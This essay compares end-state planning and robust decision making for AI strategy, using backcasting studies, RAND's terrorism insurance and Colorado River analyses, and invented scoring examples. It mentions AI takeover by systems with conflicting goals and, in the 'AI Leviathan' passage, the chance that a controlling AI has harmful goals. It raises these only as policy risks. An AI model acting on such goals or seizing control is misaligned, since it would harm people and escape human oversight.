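# Decision-making under deep uncertainty as an alternative to end-state planning for AI

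## What deep uncertainty means for AI strategy

Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a field of policy analysis for cases in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the future will unfold. Analysts at the American research institute RAND did much of the early work, and planners in water supply, flood protection, energy and defence have since used the methods. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) brought the field's theory and practice together, on the ground that decision-makers have good reason to trust their own foresight less than they once did. The field has only more recently turned to AI. Some AI strategists think the sensible first step is to decide what kind of world they want and then work back to the actions that lead there. Others doubt that anyone knows enough about AI to plan that way, and use methods for deep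 uncertainty instead.

The disagreement matters because nobody can put off the choices until the facts are known. A government has to decide now whether to license AI developers, subsidise chip factories or negotiate with a rival state. A laboratory has to divide its budget between safety research and larger models, and a philanthropic funder has to pick which research groups to support for the next few years. These choices would be easier if they knew how fast AI will advance, how hard the resulting systems will be to control, and which company or country will lead. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI policy, calls uncertain features like these strategic parameters.

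Serious opinion varies widely even on how fast AI will progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will level off, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too slowly may expose its citizens to harm, while one that acts before it understands the technology may design its measures badly, as Government Transformation reported in *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

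### Deep uncertainty and risk

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the definition that RAND still uses in nearly the same words. Deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these things:

- the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces affect one another;
- the probability distributions for the uncertain quantities in those models;
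- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI strategists disagree on all three, starting with their models of how AI will progress. If data and energy are the main limits, growth in AI's abilities should slow as developers run short of them; if AI systems begin to do a good part of AI research, it should speed up. Analysts who assume different mechanisms can therefore expect opposite futures from the same record of past progress. Strategists also disagree about where an international race would lead. One case for a race holds that the United States should build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) before its rivals do, because it would bring a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also assumes this advantage, adds that states act rationally to survive, and concludes that a race would raise the danger of war between great powers, of losing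 control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy.

On probabilities, Convergence Analysis holds that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions in this domain. This is a strong claim that some forecasters would dispute.

Disagreement over values is easier to overlook, since almost everyone in the debate says they want AI to go well. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues name three severe risks: takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands. A planner who fears takeover most may welcome a single cautious developer far ahead of the rest, while one who fears concentrated power most may regard that developer as the disaster itself. Other views are even further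 apart. According to a reader who commented on a post by Convergence Analysis, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton see AI as humanity's "mind children" and think that humans should bow out once they can no longer contribute. Even an accurate forecast would not reconcile that view with a plan for human survival.

The economist Frank Knight drew the older distinction behind the second condition in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot tell whether a particular house will burn but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. With uncertainty, nobody can assemble such a group because the situation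 is close to unique. No past society has built AI beyond human ability, so nobody can estimate the odds from earlier cases.

Knight also conceded a point that defenders of ordinary forecasting can use. He wrote that when only a single case is at stake, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. A person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and treats it like any other odds. Knight thought a sensible person seldom meets such an isolated case, since a loss in one venture may balance against a gain in another. The exception he named was a decision on which someone's whole fortune or life depends. Decisions about superintelligence, as the more worried strategists picture them, are of that sort. On Knight's reasoning, then, a government might as well write down its best guess at the odds and act on it.

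RAND's definition suggests a reply that depends on who is deciding. Knight's businessman acts on his own opinion, but a government acts together with ministries, companies, voters and allies who hold different opinions. The words "cannot agree" in the definition cover cases where there is no single guess to write down. The reply is less persuasive for a private funder whose director is content to act on her own judgement. For her, the distinction between risk and uncertainty may matter less than the literature suggests.

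### Why predicting first breaks down

Ordinary planning follows an order that Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call "predict-then-act". Analysts assemble the evidence into a best estimate of the future and then recommend the action that does best if the estimate is right. In the formal version, the planner lists the possible futures *s*, gives each a probability *p(s)*, gives each action *a* a score *u(a, s)* for how good its result would be in that future, and picks the action with the highest expected score:

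EU(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*

Planning based on predictions works well when the predictions are accurate and nobody disputes them. *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2024), a chapter in a book on climate risk, describes this approach as useful for simple problems but severely limited for complex ones with serious consequences.

In a hypothetical example, a government has money for one AI programme. It can set up a standards body that needs a decade to mature, pay for an emergency effort to put safeguards on systems that are about to arrive, or split the money between the two. Officials score each choice from 0 to 10 in each of two possible futures.

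| Programme | AI advances slowly | AI advances fast |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | 10 | 0 |
| Emergency safeguards | 4 | 8 |
| Split | 7 | 5 |

One adviser puts the chance of fast progress at 30 per cent. Her expected scores are 7.0 for the standards body, 6.4 for the split and 5.2 for the emergency effort. A second adviser puts the chance at 60 per cent and gets 4.0, 5.8 and 6.4. Each recommends the programme that the other ranks last. Both calculations are correct, and more arithmetic will not settle the disagreement because nobody can check the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues warn that people in this position may argue over projections instead of discussing solutions and end in gridlock, or become overconfident and settle on a choice that fails when the future turns out differently. If the first adviser wins the argument and AI then advances fast, the government will have a standards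 body that scores zero.

The split ranks second on both lists. It is tolerable in either future, which makes it a small example of what RAND's analysts call a robust strategy.

If the advisers differ only over the odds, and all of them will accept a compromise figure, predict-then-act may be enough. Averaging their odds gives 45 per cent, at which the expected scores are 5.5 for the standards body, 5.8 for the emergency effort and 6.1 for the split, so predict-then-act also leads to the split. The method works much less well when people also disagree about the scores. Officials who think that nobody could control the fast-arriving systems would cut the emergency effort's 8 to a 1 or a 2. Officials who care most about who ends up holding power would want to rescore everything. Averaging across people who disagree about what a good result is gives a figure that none of them would defend.

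American policy on terrorism insurance is a real example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. In 2002 Congress guaranteed that the government would compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of every size. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it would save or cost taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury used predict-then-act. They had no way to represent doubt about how a future Congress would behave, so they assumed it would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. On that assumption, the guarantee looked expensive.

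RAND's team varied the payment from none of the uninsured losses to all of them and ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both. Lempert and colleagues write that the two agencies would have reached a different answer at almost any level of compensation other than zero. Congress renewed the law, and by the analysts' own account their work contributed significantly to the debate.

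The insurance analysts could write down a model and vary its inputs. Nobody has a similarly trusted model of AI development and of how governments and companies respond to it. The insurance case therefore supports the criticism of predict-then-act more strongly than it supports the proposed alternative.

### The vocabulary of the alternatives

An end state is the condition of the world a strategist wants to bring about. Convergence Analysis proposes "existential security", in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is negligible, either permanently or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. A theory of victory adds an account of how to get there. For example, the leading states might sign a treaty against building superintelligence, inspect one another's data centres, and keep the ban until researchers can show that they know how to control such a system.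 BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, adds in its notes that a theory of victory should also hold up across a range of futures. People who start from the end state therefore do take uncertainty into account. They think the goal can stay fixed while much else remains unknown.

A robust strategy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is best in none. Protecting AI models against theft may be one, since it helps whether progress is fast or slow and no matter who leads. The makers of an adaptive plan state in advance how they will change it and on what evidence. For example, a legislature might not require licenses for AI developers today, but write into law that outside audits begin once any model passes a stated test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Lempert and colleagues write that, in their experience, robust strategies are often adaptive, because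 a plan that can change copes with more futures than a fixed one.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that nobody can reverse in practice. For example, if a small group gained sole control of the most capable AI and used it to disable every rival and every court, nobody could undo the result, even if they came to regret it. Lock-in is worst for planners who rely on correcting their mistakes, because it leaves them no way to do so. Planners with a firm end state in mind may see it differently, because they would want a good outcome to last.

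### Six positions and four disputes

The main positions differ in what they put in place of a trusted prediction.

- Some strategists choose the end state first and work backwards from it to the steps that would lead there.
- Others test a proposed plan against many futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and improve it.
- Adaptive planners decide beforehand which signals to watch and what they will do when a signal reaches an agreed value.
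- Supporters of emergent strategy let a consistent course form out of many actions and what people learn from them.
- A tradition with military roots fixes the intent, a short statement of purpose and desired result, and leaves the means to the people who act.
- Those who make a bold bet commit most of their resources to one outcome and accept failure if their assumptions are wrong, as a country would if it staked its security on winning the race that Katzke and Futerman warn against.

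A government could combine several of these positions. For instance, it might commit to an end state and adapt its route as evidence arrives. But money and political attention are limited, and the positions differ on where to spend them first. The better choice depends on four questions.

The choice of strategy for AI depends on how deep the uncertainty is. If forecasters can reduce it on the main questions, predict-then-act planning regains much of its appeal, and so does a well-chosen bet.

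It is unclear whether an adaptive plan can react in time. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were publishing an interim update because a yearly report could not keep pace with the field. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio still called the gap between the speed of the technology and the ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge" (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

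Will institutions act when the agreed signal arrives, even if acting costs them money or a lead over a rival?

Do these methods improve people's decisions, or do people mostly reach the same decisions and document them better?

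## The case for choosing the end state first

Planners who start from the end state can draw on backcasting, a method energy analysts developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Energy planning at the time usually meant forecasting a country's demand and then building enough supply to meet it. In *Energy Strategy* (1976), the physicist Amory Lovins compared two paths the United States might take over the next fifty years. One continued recent trends, with a rapid expansion of large, centralised plants, above all for electricity. The other relied on efficient use and renewable sources, with fossil fuels filling the gap during the transition. Future demand would depend partly on which path the government took, so a demand forecast could not settle the choice.

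The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the method its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). An analyst sets the policy goals first and then works out how to meet them. In *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990), Robinson proposed the same approach for environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

Karl Dreborg argued in *Essence of backcasting* (1996) that backcasting suits problems in which present trends are part of the trouble. Forecasters extend the dominant trends, so they seldom propose solutions that would break them. Someone who forecasts traffic in a growing city will probably recommend wider roads, which will bring more traffic. A backcaster starts from a city with less traffic and asks what would have had to happen first. Van der Voorn (2023), in *Backcasting for Transformative Water Management*, also notes that forecasts are reliable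 only over short periods and for stable, well-defined systems.

### A worked case: British carbon emissions

Between 2000 and 2005 the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, studied how the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60 per cent by 2050, a goal the government had adopted. Two earlier British studies had started from a target for 2050, but neither described the whole route to it. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) explains how the Tyndall team tried to describe that route.

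The team's one fixed constraint was that emissions had to fall from 165 million tonnes of carbon in 2002 to about 65 million in 2050. Almost everything else could vary, including how much energy people used. At the time, Britain consumed the equivalent of about 170 million tonnes of oil a year, and the team drafted two futures at each of four levels, 90, 130, 200 and 330 million tonnes. For each future, a spreadsheet divided demand among 15 sectors and matched it with fuels and power sources. The researchers adjusted the mix until emissions met the target. Twenty outside experts spent a day criticising the eight drafts, and the team then kept four.

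A second group of twenty, mostly from organisations that carry out energy policy, then worked backwards. They listed the "critical factors" needed by 2015 and 2030, identified the changes in technology, industry and behaviour that each required, and named policies to achieve them. For the future with the lowest energy use, they proposed a larger public transport network and measures to make private cars less attractive. The future with the highest use needed a large expansion of nuclear power, so they had to plan for siting and licensing. In a final workshop, participants chose criteria and scored the futures against them. They decided not to add up the scores, because the aim was to show the consequences of each future, not to select the best one.

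In *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios--Part II*, Anderson, Mander and colleagues (2008) presented five finished scenarios, with energy use ranging from half the current level to nearly double. They concluded that Britain could make the 60 per cent cut even with international aviation and shipping included. The routes that reduced demand looked easier to achieve, according to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on food systems.

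These findings concern feasibility under the team's own assumptions. A workshop cannot establish that a government would adopt the policies or that they would work. Mander and colleagues also admit that the stakeholders worked out full pathways for only some of the critical factors, and that the project team wrote the rest because funding was limited.

Parliament replaced the target with an 80 per cent cut in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the government moved to net zero in 2019. The Tyndall Centre's *Decarbonising the UK revisited* (2025) questions whether even net zero by 2050 is enough, or a fair British contribution. Some steps from the 2005 exercise, such as better-insulated buildings, fit the stricter goals as well as the old one. Others fit badly. For example, the pathway for the 200-million-tonne future included more airport runways, which would be much harder to justify under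 net zero.

### A theory of victory for AI

In *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), Convergence Analysis also starts from the end state and works backward, though it takes its vocabulary from war rather than energy planning. Dreborg's argument carries over to AI fairly well. If competition between companies and states is a large part of what makes AI dangerous, a planner who forecasts from today's competition will mostly find ways to live with it, while one who starts from a safe world has to ask what would end that competition.

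The essay's case for starting there rests on how risk accumulates. One could object that managing risk is a continual process that never brings it to zero. Convergence Analysis replies that this will not do for an existential risk, since any level above negligible makes catastrophe all but certain in the long run. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year and stays the same, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

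1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An annual risk of 1 per cent adds up to about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century and 87 per cent over two. The group therefore wants an "expected time to failure" of several hundred or several thousand years. If the annual risk *p* is constant, the expected time is 1/*p* years. An expected time of 300 years means a risk of one in 300 each year, which still adds up to a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century, so the lower end of this standard is looser than it sounds. At 5,000 years, the chance is 2 per cent.

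The calculation depends on the risk staying constant. If the annual risk starts at 1 per cent but falls by a tenth every year as safeguards improve, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is about 10 per cent. A society that kept improving its safeguards could therefore survive without anyone having designed a final arrangement. Convergence Analysis could fairly answer that nothing guarantees such a fall while AI keeps getting more capable, and that a risk shrinking towards zero is what it means by existential security. The argument is good evidence that risk has to keep falling, but weaker evidence that planners must settle now on the arrangement that will reduce it.

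A positive goal is supposed to have two practical benefits. The first is clarity, because working towards one outcome is easier than avoiding several. The essay compares this to chess, in which beginners often do better to learn an opening system than to memorise every trap. In the London system, for example, White puts the pieces on a familiar set of squares without thinking much about each reply. The second benefit is coherence. A measure against one danger may make another worse, and organisations that never state their goals may be working against each other without knowing it. For instance, a campaign to put all advanced development inside one secure government project could reduce theft but hinder people who fear concentrated power most.

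The coherence argument is the better of the two. The London system is a chess opening that helps beginners because it is sound against almost anything Black plays, so it illustrates a robust strategy rather than choosing an end state first. The essay's epigraph, in which the world champion José Raúl Capablanca recommends studying the endgame first, is a closer analogy. But players can master endings because the rules are fixed and others have played the positions before, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a world with superintelligence.

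### Criteria and candidates

Convergence Analysis holds that an acceptable end state has to achieve lasting existential security. It must not lead to an obviously undesirable future, and it should keep humanity's options open, which rules out a safe but mediocre world that nobody could change. The strategy for reaching it has to be plausible, so a plan to persuade every leading company to voluntarily stop at once would fail. The strategy also has to tell people what to do, so hoping that AI will run into an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify. The end state and strategy together should hold up across plausible scenarios.

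The essay examines three candidates without choosing between them. In the first, an international moratorium keeps AI below a set threshold indefinitely. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that systems below the threshold could still provide nearly all the benefits people want. A ban that held would almost by definition meet the criteria for an end state, and humanity could lift it once strong safeguards were in place. But a moratorium would be hard to achieve and enforce. States fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, and advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, promises better medicine and greater wealth. Inspectors would need unprecedented control over access to computing power. Convergence Analysis finds the historical record mixed: most states have not acquired nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers have not disarmed, and the world had decades to respond to climate change.

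The second candidate, the "AI Leviathan", is a single, well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer could impose it, or several states could set it up together. This would solve the enforcement problem, but a mistake in its design might be permanent. The proposal also leaves open who would build it, when it would take power and whose interests it would serve.

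Convergence Analysis adds a rule for comparing this candidate with the first. Under the rule, the enforcer is not worth building if the first such system is more likely to have harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed without an enforcer. The rule seems to be wrong. If the chance of harmful goals is 30 per cent and an unaided moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success, the enforcer should not be built under the rule, even though it would have a 70 per cent chance of working. The chance of harmful goals should instead be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Even that comparison needs an adjustment, because people might recover from a failed moratorium but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

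Defensive acceleration, the third candidate, takes its name from an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Governments would fund and favour protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and pandemic defences, so that defence stays ahead of attack. No technology would be permanently off-limits. But companies seeking profit have little reason to develop protective technologies first, and sometimes nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders. The group suspects that this approach would work better alongside another theory, such as a moratorium, than alone.

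### How a chosen end state can go wrong

An end state may rest on a false assumption. The British 60 per cent target came from a calculation of what would stabilise atmospheric carbon dioxide at about 550 parts per million, but Mander and colleagues point out that the calculation left out international aviation and shipping. Britain could have met the target and still missed its purpose. A moratorium on AI rests on a comparable assumption, that dangerous systems will always need large and visible stocks of chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, would lower the permitted amount of computing power as training methods become more efficient. But if they improved enough, the limit would reach ordinary computers, and enforcing it would be a completely different task.

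The route to an end state may also rest on a false assumption. According to Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted an international authority to control all uranium in 1945, and thought the United States could impose it while it alone had the bomb. He expected any wars this required to be brief. Albert Einstein disagreed, and wrote that no military leader had suggested America could force a Russian surrender without a ground invasion and heavy losses. Both men wanted the world to bring nuclear weapons under common control, but that agreement didn't settle the military question on which Russell's plan depended.

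What people want from an end state can also change, as it did in Britain when climate science advanced and the government tightened its goal. The essay's requirement that an end state keep options open partly protects against this. Such an end state keeps the good life possible without describing it, an idea close to what the philosopher William MacAskill calls viatopia. But keeping options open is itself a value, and people who think the benefits of superintelligence are worth a gamble would not accept an indefinite ban as neutral between their view and the cautious one.

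Backcasting has little to offer on the harder problem of rivals. The Tyndall team worked for a country with one government, and its workshop participants mostly accepted the 60 per cent limit. AI has no such planner. A country that announced the Leviathan as its end state would give every other country a reason to race it or sabotage it. Even a cooperative end state can be unstable. In the essay's comments, one reader suggested a world in which a few AI powers avoid conflict through deterrence. Another replied that this balance could not be expected to hold as the machines became more intelligent, and would fail within a few years.

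### How much the conditional version concedes

Convergence Analysis, which also maps scenarios for AI, has an answer to some of these objections. It says a robust theory of victory is probably "a set of conditionals" rather than one end state with one strategy, for example pursuing end state A with strategy X if scenario 1 holds and end state B with strategy Y if scenario 2 holds. Where no theory is clearly best, it prefers measures that support several, such as stronger organisations for AI governance. It would go "all in" on one theory or a compatible few only if there were too few such measures.

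This concedes a great deal to adaptive planning, because if the end state differs between scenarios, the only fixed goals are existential security and keeping options open. Few adaptive planners would object to those goals. Flood planners, for example, keep changing their defences but agree that the city should stay dry. The essay does not specify what evidence would show that scenario 2 had arrived or who would decide to change course, which adaptive planners regard as central.

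Preparing for one branch can also close off another. A government might plan to join a moratorium if AI proves hard to control, and to build the enforcer if control proves easy and its rivals refuse to cooperate. To keep the second branch open, it has to stay ahead in development, but its lead gives rivals a reason to doubt that it would honour a moratorium. If researchers then find that control is hard, a moratorium may no longer be possible.

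Working back from an end state is still useful because it shows which preparations take a long time. A moratorium, for example, would require inspectors to know where the advanced chips are, and setting up the records and the treaty could take years. A government that only waited for signs of danger might have no response ready when they appeared. The conditional version is therefore best understood as a way to find out which options an adaptive plan must prepare early.

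Water planners have tried to join the two approaches openly. Van der Voorn, Pahl-Wostl and Quist (2012), in *Combining backcasting and adaptive management for climate adaptation in coastal regions*, added backcasting to adaptive management, a cycle in which managers assess a problem, make a policy, carry it out and monitor the results before they start again. Their combined method has five steps:

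1. Analyse the problem and draw up several scenarios for the surroundings that planners do not control.
2. Agree on a vision of the desired future.
3. Turn the vision into goals.
4. Work backwards from the goals to a sequence of actions that should perform well in all the scenarios.
5. Monitor the results, and revise the actions or the goals themselves.

They compared this model with a plan that the water agency for the Breede-Overberg region, near Cape Town, drew up in 2010. The agency refused to plan from projected trends. Residents, farmers and officials agreed on a vision for 2030, "Quality Water for All Forever", and the agency described three possible futures, from broad cooperation to social breakdown. The plan set a direction for twenty years but fixed actions for only five, after which the law required a review. The AI essay offers less, because it sets no date for reconsideration.

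The plan had weaknesses too. The agency gave priority to the most cooperative of its three futures, partly because it suited the agency's management style, so the plan may be least prepared for the future in which the agency would need the most help. Van der Voorn and colleagues also found that the timetable left little room for surprises, and recommended leaving slack between each action's earliest and latest starting dates. Their study can't show whether the plan worked, because they observed the planning from outside and the minister had not yet approved the plan when they wrote.

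Later backcasting studies have taken more account of uncertainty. Van Vliet and Kok (2013), in *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies*, worked back from one objective in four different European futures, including a market-led one and a "Fortress Europe". In *Advancing participatory backcasting for climate change adaptation planning*, van der Voorn, Quist and colleagues reviewed ten climate adaptation cases on three continents. They recommended adding robust elements and the ability to switch between pathways, and called for more help in using the results in decisions.

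## Robust decision making

The backcasting studies that took uncertainty most seriously ended up looking for steps that work in several futures. Analysts at RAND developed a method for finding such steps, called robust decision making. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues asked how people can "choose actions today that will be consistent with our long-term interests", rather than what the long-term future will bring. Analysts using the method start with a plan that somebody has already proposed, run it through many simulated futures, find where it fails, improve it and test it again.

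### Testing a plan against many futures

Analysts begin by sorting the problem under four headings, together with the people who have a stake in the decision. RAND abbreviates the headings as XLRM:

- X stands for the uncertain factors that the decision-makers do not control, such as rainfall.
- L stands for the policy levers, the things they can do, such as building a pipeline.
- R stands for the relationships that turn a choice and a future into a result, usually in the form of a computer model.
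- M stands for the measures by which the participants will judge the result, such as cost and reliability of supply.

The analysts then create the futures, each of which is a set of values for the uncertain factors. They can rarely test every combination. The 17 factors in the terrorism insurance analysis would give about 129 million combinations even if each had only three possible values. Analysts therefore test a sample, often chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each factor into as many equal slices as there are futures in the sample and uses each slice exactly once. A few hundred futures can then cover the whole range of each factor. The analysts run every candidate plan through the same futures and record the results, without saying how likely any future is.

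One way to compare the results is by regret. If *u(a, s)* is again the score of plan *a* in future *s*, and best(*s*) is the highest score that any candidate plan gets in that future, then

regret(*a*, *s*) = best(*s*) − *u(a, s)*

For the government that had money for one AI programme, funding the standards body gives a regret of 0 if AI advances slowly and 8 if it advances fast. Funding the emergency effort gives a regret of 6 if AI advances slowly and 0 if it advances fast. Splitting the money gives a regret of 3 either way. A planner who follows the minimax regret rule, which picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, will split the money without estimating the odds.

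Analysts who use robust decision making don't have to follow that rule. They often use regret only to sort the results, counting a plan as failing in any future where its regret exceeds an agreed limit. They can also define failure by a fixed standard, such as a minimum reservoir level.

### Finding the conditions for failure

After thousands of runs, the analysts have a long table of successes and failures. They then look for a short description of what the failures have in common, a step known as scenario discovery. They often use an algorithm for this, the Patient Rule Induction Method or PRIM, which works like someone trimming a block of wood:

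1. The algorithm starts with a "box" that contains all the runs.
2. It tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5 per cent of the runs, from either end of the range of each factor.
3. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats the process until few runs remain.
4. It tries moving the edges outwards again, in case an earlier cut went too far.
5. The analyst looks at the series of boxes and chooses one.

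The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little damage.

An analyst choosing a box has to balance its density, the share of its runs that are failures, against its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains. Suppose that a licensing plan for AI fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. One box might contain the 150 runs in which governments have less than two years' warning and can see less than half of the world's advanced chips. If 120 of those runs are failures, the box has a density of 80 per cent and a coverage of 60 per cent. Narrowing the box further might leave 80 runs, 76 of them failures, which would raise density to 95 per cent but lower coverage to 38 per cent. Analysts also prefer boxes that involve few factors, since officials have to understand and remember them.

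The result is a scenario in ordinary language, in which warning is short, chips are hard to track, and the plan tends to fail. An official who doubted the plan from the start may have had the same worry, but now everyone can discuss whether those conditions are plausible. A failure rate of 20 per cent in the runs does not mean that the plan has a 20 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts chose which futures to sample.

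The analysts then improve the plan. Some additions, such as an emergency power to halt training, are hedges, which help if the bad conditions arrive. Others, such as a register of chips, are shaping actions, which make those conditions less likely. The analysts run the revised plan through the futures again, sometimes several times, and often add new futures designed to break it. They usually finish with charts that show what each plan would give up to do better in a particular set of futures, and leave the choice to the decision-makers.

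### An invented example

The following example and its scores are invented. A government has to choose a policy on advanced AI, and its advisers score each plan from 0 to 100 in three futures. They start with two plans. Under the end-state plan, the government immediately commits to a treaty that caps AI below a fixed threshold. Under the adaptive plan, it sets few limits today and tightens them as agreed warning signs appear.

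The adaptive plan does badly if harm comes suddenly, because the government waits for a warning that never arrives. The advisers therefore add a third plan, which is the adaptive plan plus inspectors, legal powers and technical controls kept ready to halt dangerous systems within days. These cost money and put off some investors, so the third plan scores a little lower if progress is slow. The table shows regrets in brackets.

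| Plan | Slow progress | Fast progress with warning | Sudden harm without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state plan | 40 (40) | 70 (5) | 75 (0) | 40 |
| Adaptive plan | 80 (0) | 75 (0) | 30 (45) | 45 |
| Adaptive plan with a stop | 72 (8) | 75 (0) | 55 (20) | 20 |

The plan with a stop has by far the smallest maximum regret, though it is not the only plan with the best score in any future.

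The advisers can now bring in probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of sudden harm, and divide the remaining chance equally between the other two futures. The expected scores are then:

- end-state plan: 55 + 20*p*
- adaptive plan: 77.5 − 47.5*p*
- adaptive plan with a stop: 73.5 − 18.5*p*

The adaptive plan is best if *p* is below about 0.14, the version with a stop is best from there up to about 0.48, and the end-state plan is best above that. Without the version with a stop, the choice between the other two plans would change at one in three, so an adviser who put the chance of sudden harm at 20 per cent would disagree with one who put it at 40 per cent. Both advisers prefer the version with a stop when it is available, so the government can act before they settle their disagreement about the chance of harm.

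If the stop fails, however, the third plan scores 30 in the sudden-harm future instead of 55, and its largest regret rises to 45. The end-state plan's largest regret, 40, would then be the smallest of any plan. The government would also have paid for the stop and got nothing from it, since the ordinary adaptive plan would do at least as well in every future.

A partly successful stop could still be worthwhile. By the minimax regret rule, the third plan remains the best choice as long as it scores above 35 in the sudden-harm future, only 5 points more than it would with no stop at all. An official maximising the expected score would need the plan to score higher than that if she thought sudden harm fairly likely. Either way, the advisers can now investigate a narrower question: whether anyone could halt the systems in time. Engineers can test at least parts of this in advance.

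### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. A 1922 agreement and a 1944 treaty allot 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year to seven American states and Mexico. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) In January 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began a study of whether the river system would hold up over the next 50 years. *Adapting to a changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's part in the study. The states and the bureau jointly funded and managed the work, and RAND's analysts joined a team of bureau staff and engineering consultants, according to RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012). The bureau tried out robust decision making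 in a pilot before using it in the study.

The team drew many possible sequences of river flow from historical measurements, evidence of the ancient climate, and climate models. It combined these with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, which produced 23,508 futures. The team then used the bureau's existing model of the river and its 12 main reservoirs to simulate each of these futures month by month from 2012 to 2060.

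The team focused on two ways the system could fail. The upstream states might not pass downstream an average of 7.5 million acre-feet a year over ten years, or the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, might fall below 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the downstream states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow dropped below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. The team named this scenario "Low Historical Supply" because the historical record already contained such conditions. The scenario in which the upstream states fell short, "Declining Supply", appeared only in projections of the future climate.

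The participants then put together four packages of measures, including conservation in cities and on farms, reuse of wastewater, and desalination. One package emphasised reliable supply and another the environment. A third contained every measure in either of these, and the fourth contained only the measures they had in common. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set values, the manager started the next measure on the list, so the measures had no fixed start dates.

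In the Declining Supply futures, the reliability package and the package that included every measure did most to keep Lake Mead from falling critically low, and they cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost less, between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year. The package limited to common measures was cheaper and easier to agree on, but that limit also meant it could do less.

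Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, extended the work in 2015, measuring regret as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Doing nothing new led to high regret in dry futures, while carrying out every measure at once led to high regret in wet ones, presumably because much of the spending would be unnecessary. Adaptive strategies had more even results, but they still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

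Bloom also examined how quickly a planner would recognise a bad future. In one simulation, the river's flow stayed near its historical average until 2020 and then declined severely. In 2012 the planner gave a 50 per cent probability to declining supply, 25 per cent to severe decline and 25 per cent to all the milder futures. By 2040 she had ruled out the milder futures, but she still could not be sure that the decline was severe. The futures required very different responses, however. Planners preparing for a long drought like those in the historical record would need measures totalling 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030. If the severe decline was under way, they would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

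Some futures were too severe for any of the packages. Bloom calculated that if the chance of severe decline was about 30 per cent, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets or new technologies. As with the thresholds in the invented example, analysts who could not agree on the probability of severe decline could still say how high it had to be before the strategy should change.

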